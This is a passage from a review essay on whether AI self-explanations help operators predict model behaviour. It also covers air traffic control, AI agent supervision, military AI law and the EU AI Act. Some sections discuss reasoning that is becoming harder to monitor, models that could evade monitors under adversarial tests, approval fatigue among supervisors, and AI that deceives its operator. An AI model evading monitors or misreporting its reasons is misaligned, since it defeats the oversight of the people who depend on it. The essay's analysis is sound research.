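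But the other models' explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit, so another competent model's guess at the reasons helps a predictor almost as much as a self-explanation does.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge. Another possibility is that GPT-5.2 gives great weight to length of service whenever it deals with resignations. Its explanation would then mention length of service, and its next answer would depend on it, even if the model had no access to whatever produced the first answer. The distinction matters to an investigator who has to establish the real reason for one decision, though not to an operator who only wants to predict the model. An explanation that reflects a habit of citing a factor is weaker evidence that the factor affected the decision than an explanation based on access to what produced the decision.

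### Smaller gains for better predictors

The two strongest predictors gained about five points from the explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12. Mayne and colleagues argue that a strong predictor has less room to improve. The normalised gain is supposed to correct for this, but it is also lower for the two strongest predictors, at about 23% compared with 33% to 36% for the other three. The two strongest were not the best models available at the time, so a better predictor might gain even less.

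Part of the improvement may also come from explanations making a model's first answer look firm. When the answer stayed the same, predictors without the explanation wrongly expected a change in 17% to 39% of cases. With the explanation, they did so in 12% to 20%. An explanation could reduce these errors simply by making predictors expect fewer changes overall. Hase and Bansal guarded against this by making the output change in half of their test cases. Mayne and colleagues instead balanced the correct answers to the questions, which does not control how often the model's answer changes.

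Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also found that explanations helped a weaker predictor more than a stronger one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 explained their answers to yes-or-no questions that need some general knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. With these explanations, the weaker predictor, GPT-3.5, improved by about 31 points at predicting answers to follow-up questions, and the stronger, GPT-4.1, improved by about 15 points.

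These gains are larger than those Mayne and colleagues found, mainly because Hong and Roth let the judges decline to guess and counted that as a wrong prediction. In one comparison, the explanations mostly made the judge, GPT-4.1, more willing to guess. It guessed on 77% of the questions without explanations and on 92% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions where it did guess rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen by about seven points instead of 15.

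### More confidence than accuracy

Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, all university students. The volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them, and had to guess every time. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

With 700 predictions in each phase, the margin of error on that difference is about five points either way, so the study can't show whether the explanations helped people. The study also had no control group, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The rise in confidence is much larger, and it should worry operators because a clinician who feels sure she knows what the model will do next is less likely to check.

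The participants' written reasoning gives some idea of when explanations work. Participants predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant used an explanation's mention that school lunch programmes serve eligible students to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Participants predicted poorly when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a plausible detail led them to abandon a correct prediction.

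The judges were poor substitutes for these people, matching their yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered. Automated tests can cover thousands of cases cheaply, but a developer can't assume an explanation that helps GPT-4.1 will also help a clinician.

### Asking a model to reverse its own answer

A model can also explain its classification of a text by editing the text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. The researchers gave the edited text back to the same model to see whether the classification changed. This kind of explanation suits operators well because they can check it by running the model on the edited text.

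The study covered ten models with between one billion and more than 70 billion parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and how one sentence related logically to another. Larger models flipped their own answers more often, with the rate rising by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. That trend can't continue for long because the rate can't exceed 100%.

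Kalyvas and colleagues also asked each model to identify the key evidence for its answer before editing the text. The edits then became smaller and overlapped more with the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. The instruction made the explanations more plausible but less faithful, so an operator judging by eye would have chosen the explanations produced with it.

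The link with size may arise because larger models are better at writing negative reviews, not because they are better at predicting their own answers. Changing "a delight" to "a bore" will probably reverse the label any competent classifier gives. The study tested each model only on its own edits. If another model's edits flipped the answers just as often, the result would show skill at the task rather than self-knowledge.

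### When the predictor solves the task instead

The same suspicion applies to automated predictors. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) re-examined ConSim, a test Poché and others had developed a year earlier. In ConSim, a language model acts as the simulator, learning about a text classifier from examples and explanations and then predicting the classifier's outputs for new texts. The texts are balanced so that the classifier mislabels half of them, so a simulator that always gave the correct label for the text would score 50%.

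Simulators scored above 70% on several datasets when given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 70%, a simulator must agree with the classifier on at least two fifths of its mistakes, so the two evidently found the same texts difficult. Adding explanations changed the predictions little. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the correct answer almost every time, whatever they were shown about the classifier. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

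Poché and colleagues suggest that simulators mainly solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanations. They call this a hypothesis, because the explanations may instead have contained little new information. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the hypothesis.

One version of ConSim is designed to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the simulator has to learn what they mean. Poché and colleagues got around this with an empty explanation that only linked each label to its real name, such as "surgeon". The simulator could then go back to solving the task itself. The empty explanation contained nothing about how the classifier worked, but it scored higher than every genuine method they tested.

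These experiments used conventional classifiers, and a separate small language model generated the written reasons, so none of them involved self-explanations. The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger ones might make better use of the explanations. The criticism applies to studies of self-explanation only where they share the same weaknesses.

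### What a baseline can and cannot rule out

Mayne and colleagues' predictors could also have solved the medical questions themselves, but they could do that with or without the explanation, so subtracting one result from the other removes this effect. The hidden-label problem doesn't arise, because the predictors knew what the answers meant and saw the model's first answer in both conditions. Other objections still apply after the subtraction.

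| Objection | Does a with-and-without comparison answer it? | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor uses its own knowledge of the task | Yes | The comparison itself |
| The explanation adds facts that help the predictor solve the task | No | Another model's explanation of the same answer |
| The explanation reveals hidden class names | No | A rival text that only names the class |
| The explanation makes the predictor expect no change, or guess more often | No | As many changed answers as unchanged ones, and compulsory guesses |
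| The predictor ignores a good explanation | No, because the gain is zero, as it is for a useless one | Stronger predictors, and people |
| A minority of explanations mislead badly | No, because the average hides them | Separate counts of errors corrected and errors caused |

The comparison with other models' explanations is therefore the best evidence in this literature. Another model's explanation supports the same answer, so it should make that answer look just as firm and contain many of the same useful facts. Self-explanations still have an advantage of up to 4.3 points, which is hard to explain unless they carry some information about the particular model. The much larger headline figure of up to 36.5% can't be interpreted this way, although it may still describe a practical benefit.

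### Readable reasoning against capability

Many recent language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have people or other software check these steps for signs of misbehaviour, and call a model monitorable to the extent that these checks detect it. Because the steps can influence the answer, they may be better evidence of the model's reasons than an explanation it writes afterwards.

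Mayne and colleagues found that the short explanations Qwen 3 models wrote for users were more helpful for predicting their behaviour than the models' chains of thought. The chains of thought averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and predictors may have had trouble finding what mattered in them. Someone looking for misconduct, however, may need the details that a summary omits.

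Writing out every step takes time and computing power, so developers have a reason to let models do more of the work internally, where nobody can read it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looped Transformers, a more efficient design in which data passes through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could not read a model's reasoning at all. Their concern was not necessarily that the design had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

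OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's reasoning compared with earlier models in the documentation it published with the model in September 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. A year earlier, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper that called readable reasoning a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight, according to Gizmodo.

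OpenAI qualifies the finding in its safety overview. The company's tests indicate that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was told to try. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security restrictions. The company says keeping reasoning monitorable is a core goal of its research.

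If both findings are right, Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but its reasoning is harder to read. An operator who cares mainly about predictable behaviour might accept that trade-off. But the evidence of good behaviour comes from tests, and readable reasoning is most valuable in untested conditions, where an operator has little other evidence.

Astra does not prove that developers must give up readability to gain capability. It is one model that differs from its predecessor in many ways, and OpenAI's figures don't isolate the cause. Self-explanations would also still be of some use for prediction if a model's reasoning were opaque. The Gemma 3 models write no chain of thought before answering, yet the explanations of the three largest had a normalised gain of 35.0%, about as high as any other family's. But an operator would lose a way to check the explanation against the steps that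 led to the answer. That check matters most if a model has an incentive to misreport its reasons, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their tests involved no clear incentive to do so.

### Testing a model whose reasons are known

Researchers could settle much of this dispute with a model whose real reasons they had put there themselves. They could train a language model to assess ventilator patients by an unusual rule, for example one that ignores breathing rate in patients with chronic lung disease. They would first confirm on many cases that the model followed the rule, then ask it to explain individual answers. Clinicians and strong predictor models would forecast its answers to new cases after reading one of four things:

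- the answer alone;
- the model's own explanation;
- an explanation of the same answer by a different model;
- an explanation of the same answer by a copy of the model from before the training.

The copy would have the same general habits but would not have learned the rule. If the trained model's explanations led to better forecasts than the copy's, the trained model would have to be using something it had learned about how it now decides. The answer should change in half of the new cases, and everyone should have to make a forecast for each case. The researchers should also repeat the experiment in a setting that gives the model an incentive to misreport.

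If people are right about 80% of the time, detecting a difference of four percentage points takes around 1,600 predictions per group, and more if each clinician makes many of them. That is feasible for a large hospital network, but not for a study with 28 volunteers.

If clinicians best predicted changes in the model's answers when they saw its own explanations, a hospital would have good reason to show them. If the different model's explanations worked equally well, the hospital could show whichever were clearest and give the model's own no special authority. If the explanations raised clinicians' confidence but not their accuracy, leaving them out would be safer.

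## What different operators need and what the law requires

Writers who disagree about the aims of explanation often have different operators in mind. Zerilli writes about decisions that somebody may have to defend, while Wood writes about soldiers who have no time to read. The disagreement might therefore disappear once we specify what the operator is doing, how much time they have and how much they know. Air traffic control is a good test of this, because the same controller may have seconds to separate two aircraft and then an hour to write a report about it.

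### What controllers want explained

Software can now warn an air traffic controller (ATCO) that two aircraft are on course to pass too close together, and advise how to separate them. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want such advice explained. The controllers imagined a busy sector at peak time, in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. They then considered 11 goals they might have in that situation. The table shows the goals for which the answers were easiest to count.

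| The controller's goal | Wanted an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Document the decision in a report | 8 |
| Justify the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learn new ways to resolve conflicts | 6 |
| Find out why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Settle a disagreement with the advice | 4 |
| Decide whether to trust an unfamiliar system | 3, two of them only on request |
| Act on advice that matches their own plan | 1, only on request |

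Nearly all of the eight controllers wanted explanations for reports and supervisors, but they ranked these as the least important of the 11 goals. One called them more suitable for managers. Ensuring safety had the highest median rank, and the controllers wanted explanations for that too. With so few participants, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant.

The answers partly fit the idea from robot planning that a machine should explain itself when it surprises its operator. Controllers didn't need a reason when the advice matched what they would have done. But only half wanted one when they disagreed with the advice, partly because some would reject it and move on. Five of the eight saw no use for explanations when they doubted the system, and one said they would then be sceptical of any information it gave them. This suggests that explanations may not win over reluctant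 operators.

What controllers wanted from an explanation depended as much on when they would use it as on their goal. Two controllers who wanted to learn from the system preferred to do so after their shift. One of them said there was no room for creativity during live work, because it makes a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team. For live use, controllers suggested a few keywords or a "Why?" button that highlights the relevant traffic on the radar screen. For later review, they wanted pictures and the full traffic context.

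These were opinions about an imaginary system, and people can want an explanation that doesn't help them. Fennedy and colleagues also review trials of working prototypes, where the results were less favourable to explanations. In two of them, controllers preferred the display without explanations. In another, controllers saw explanations that LIME, SHAP and a third tool produced for predictions of take-off delays, and complained that the features in the charts had little operational relevance.

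A European project called MAHALO separately varied how much its software revealed about its advice and how closely the advice conformed to the controller's own way of working. According to Fennedy and colleagues, only conformance, not transparency, affected the results. That supports the case for predictable behaviour, but conformance has a drawback they don't discuss. Software that copies a controller's habits will also tend to copy that controller's mistakes, so it can't serve as a check on them.

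### Watching Hawk and Falcon

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while two software agents directed traffic in a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, works out plans for a group of aircraft together and looks for the best combination.

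When the controller selected an aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that had constrained the agent's choice. It also listed the agent's recent instructions and, for Falcon, drew the planned routes. The researchers chose these features after talking to controllers, who already think about traffic in terms of which aircraft affect each other.

The display let controllers diagnose some faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because a faster one behind might catch up with it. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, so the gap was closing by one nautical mile every five minutes. They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft catching up with each other, a weakness they could expect to see again. So they had learned something about the agent's overall behaviour from a local explanation, as DARPA had hoped.

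In another case, the controllers could see the fault but not its cause. Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation, and they said they didn't understand why. Falcon's plans gave them more information, but one controller called it "a lot to interpret".

The controllers often trusted the agents less because of what they learned. They grew steadily more negative about an agent if it repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets people judge whether to trust an agent but doesn't guarantee that they will. A transparent and safe agent could still lose the controllers' trust, because they also expected it to meet their professional standards.

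This looks healthier than what happened in the online experiments in which explanations made people agree with bad advice. The controllers knew enough to question the display, and it showed them something they could check against the traffic. It is less certain that they were right to lose trust. Professional standards reflect custom as well as safety, and an agent that departs only from custom may deserve more trust than it gets.

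The findings are preliminary, and the paper doesn't report how many controllers took part. Nobody counted the faults the controllers missed or tested whether they could predict the agents' next instructions.

### Expertise and the cost of reading

An explanation that helps a beginner can hinder an expert. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, by Paleja and colleagues, reports two experiments in the building game Minecraft, in which a software robot gathered materials and a person used them to build a house.

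In one experiment, 48 people watched recordings of the game that paused every two minutes for questions. They saw either no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, or a small decision tree showing how it chose its actions. Neither explanation helped them perceive what was happening, since they could already see both players' screens. Both helped them understand the robot's decisions, but only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what it would do.

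In the other experiment, 30 people played the game themselves, and the researchers measured how long each team took to finish the house. They divided the players into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built the same house alone.

| Players | With the short phrase | With the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Faster than with no explanation | No faster than with no explanation |
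| Experts | Slower than with no explanation (both kinds taken together) | Slower than with no explanation (both kinds taken together) |

Experts were even slower when the display also showed how the robot inferred what they were doing. Yet players overall rated the robot with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations, although both robots were programmed the same way.

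The tree was the most helpful explanation for prediction and the best liked, but it didn't make either group faster. People who watched the game had time to study the tree, whereas players had to stop building to read it. Choosing explanations by a prediction test alone is therefore a problem, because the test doesn't measure how much reading them interrupts the work.

The experts may also have had little left to learn, because the robot was designed to cooperate and, the researchers suggest, already did roughly what an experienced player would expect. But these experts were young people who were good at Minecraft, and none of them had worked with the robot before. Expertise in a task is different from expertise in the machine, so a controller with years of experience may still be a novice with Falcon.

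By contrast, studying the display is part of the job for operators who have to approve or reject a plan before anything happens. The National Academies committee reports the results of a 2016 trial by Mercado and colleagues, in which people directed several unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that recommended plans. The basic display showed what the agent was proposing, and fuller versions added its reasoning and then its uncertainty.

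| Added to the display | Correct use of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | +11% | +12% |
| Uncertainty as well | +2% | +14% |

People caught more bad plans without rejecting more good ones, which did not happen in the experiments on beer reviews and logic questions. Information about uncertainty helped mainly with bad plans, where operators most need help if accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one.

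Adding information didn't raise perceived workload in this trial or in most of the others the committee cites, though one study found an increase when the display included uncertainty. There is less evidence about decision speed, and it is older. In a 1990 study, people took longer to decide when the system reported high confidence in its recommendations, and a 1994 study found that the time depended on how the display conveyed confidence. The committee also warns that the studies added very different kinds of information, so it is hard to say which kind helped.

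### People who supervise AI agents

Someone who asks an AI agent to write software or sort out a database is both its user and its supervisor. The agent works through many steps, uses other programs and sometimes stops to ask permission. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement weakens the human abilities it depends on.

One reason is that an agent can produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and its questions arrive one after another. People develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. Suppose an agent asks for permission 200 times in a day and one of the requests would delete the wrong files. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.5% of the time, and the 199 harmless approvals will reinforce the habit of not looking.

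People also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Reading the plan is a sensible way to save time, since it is short and describes what the agent should do, but an operator who reads only the plan won't notice when the agent departs from it.

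Practice doesn't solve this the way Wood hopes it will for handlers. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to take over from it. A developer who has let an agent write all the code for a year knows the agent better but may be worse at judging the code.

The proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating supervisors, as other industries do with tiring work. The position paper that proposes them draws on earlier studies of automation and doesn't test whether they work with agents. These measures would also slow the work down, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that developers judge agents largely by speed, accuracy and throughput.

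Another paragraph of explanation at every step would probably make things worse for these supervisors. They would benefit more from an agent that can't take certain actions and asks for attention only when a step is hard to undo. Its request should state what will change, such as which files it will delete, because the supervisor has to judge that change.

### How much of the dispute is left

What operators need from an explanation depends largely on their task, time and expertise. An air traffic controller with two aircraft converging needs advice that she can foresee or check at a glance, and that evening she needs the reasons behind it for her report. These needs don't conflict, and no single explanation has to meet both.

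But the jobs are connected, because a controller who accepts familiar advice without asking why may have to explain it later, when the traffic has gone and the software may have changed. The system would have to record what determined its advice at the time, even if nobody wanted to read the record then. Otherwise she will have only a plausible reconstruction, which may not match the system's actual reasons.

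The operator's situation also doesn't determine who should bear a risk, which is a question for law and policy. An operator may be content with a machine she can predict but can't explain, while the people it could injure are not. The longest-running debate about this concerns weapons.

### Foreseeing and understanding a weapon

When UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament institute, published Holland Michel's study in 2020, governments had no agreed definition of predictability or understandability in military AI. UNIDIR's announcement of the study, *Mystery Machines* (2020), notes that it was also unclear how to measure or enforce an appropriate level of either. The study's recommendations included shared definitions and standard metrics for grading systems, according to the summary in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*.

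In *Predictability & understanding technology*, written for the campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that the user of a weapon must be able to say beforehand what external conditions will trigger it to apply force. The user doesn't need to know the code. But if a weapon has learned to recognise tanks and nobody knows which features it responds to, the user can only say that it attacks things that look like tanks. They would ban systems that users can't understand well enough to predict, and they consider it unacceptable for a weapon to change its own targeting criteria once it is in use.

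Minor and colleagues demand global explanation for the sake of prediction. Their standard is stricter than Wood's proposal, because under it a handler should not use a system if they can foresee what it will do but cannot name the conditions that trigger it.

The Red Cross took a similar position in 2021, recommending that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. These requirements are close to the three aims of explanation, but they apply to the weapon's effects, so a soldier could meet them without an account of every internal calculation.

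Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, finds that governments mean different things when they promise transparency in military AI. Some mean that their own commanders should understand a system well enough to intervene when it goes wrong. Others also mean telling outsiders something about how they test their systems. Armed forces find internal transparency easier to accept because disclosure to outsiders could reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Marijan expects voluntary measures that give operators a general understanding of how a system functions but leave accountability unresolved. She adds that forces in Ukraine use commercial products that may never have been adequately tested for war.

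Lawyers are still debating whether good test results can make up for a lack of explanation. The law of armed conflict prohibits indiscriminate attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its results, and whether passing tests is enough when the system may have been right for the wrong reasons. The self-driving car that stopped for a cyclist it had not planned for shows that this worry is realistic.

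Human soldiers make mistakes too, but Boothby thinks people can usually identify and learn from them, which may be impossible with an opaque system. He doesn't conclude that the law forbids every system nobody can explain. He expects states to require a higher degree of trustworthiness where errors would be worse. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require complete confidence. He also expects a state fighting for its survival to pursue any technology that promises a significant advantage.

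Much of the burden would then fall on weapon reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon is lawful in its intended circumstances of use. Commanders may generally assume that the weapons they receive have passed. Boothby wants testers to reproduce the data and tasks the system will meet in use, and to check that it reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. He says they need a complete list of what could make the system go wrong, including enemy hacking and deception by the AI itself.

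Testers can't be sure that such a list is complete, and a system that deceives its operator can hardly be relied on to report the deception. The proposal also calls for much more thorough testing of the system than of the person using it. A reviewer could certify a weapon without finding out whether trained soldiers can tell, in realistic conditions, what it is about to attack.

### The EU AI Act and the three aims

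The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Three of its articles deal with what people must be able to find out about civilian systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or built into many medical devices. Each article applies to different people, and the table shows which of the three aims each mainly serves.

| Article | Who benefits | What they must get | Main aim |
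|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation or person using the system | Instructions covering its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks, and help in interpreting its output | Conveying general behaviour |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it | General behaviour, with support for judging single outputs |
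| 86 | A person significantly affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Justifying one decision |

Article 13 comes closest to what Bansal and colleagues recommend for operators. Suppliers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. If a supplier reported only the ventilator software's overall accuracy of 87%, clinicians wouldn't know that the errors were concentrated among lung patients. The words "where appropriate" make it debatable when such a breakdown is necessary. Suppliers must likewise provide information that helps to explain single outputs only where applicable, so Article 13 doesn't require every system to produce a local explanation.

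Article 14 concerns operators most directly. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but don't address whether they realistically can at each decision. Someone who approves hundreds of outputs a day may have a stop button and a clear manual and still miss an important one.

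The right in Article 86 belongs to the affected person, but an operator may have to supply the explanation. If a company rejects an applicant after its software ranked her low, she can ask what part the ranking played and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but it can be both and still misstate what determined the ranking. A hiring manager who wants to answer truthfully therefore also needs a faithful account from the software. The right covers only listed uses, such as employment and credit. A patient whose doctor relied on the ventilator software could not normally invoke the right, because the Act would class that software as high-risk for being part of a medical device rather than for a listed use.

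None of the three articles requires evidence that operators can predict what the system will do. Article 14 comes nearest, because overseers must be able to detect "unexpected performance", which requires them to have expectations. But it sets no test of whether those expectations are right. Elsewhere, the Act requires developers to test high-risk systems and deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence and training, but these rules cover the system and the overseer separately. A supplier could go further by asking trained overseers to predict the system's output on new cases, including cases where it is known to be weak, and reporting how often they were right and how many errors they caught.

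Operators will wait longer than planned for Articles 13 and 14 to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections include both articles.

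| Kind of high-risk system | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as hiring, education or credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review, so the change came less than a week beforehand.

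It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. It is in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't cover it directly, and the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 appears to apply. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that decides which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A rejected applicant who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore be told that the system does not yet legally count as high-risk.
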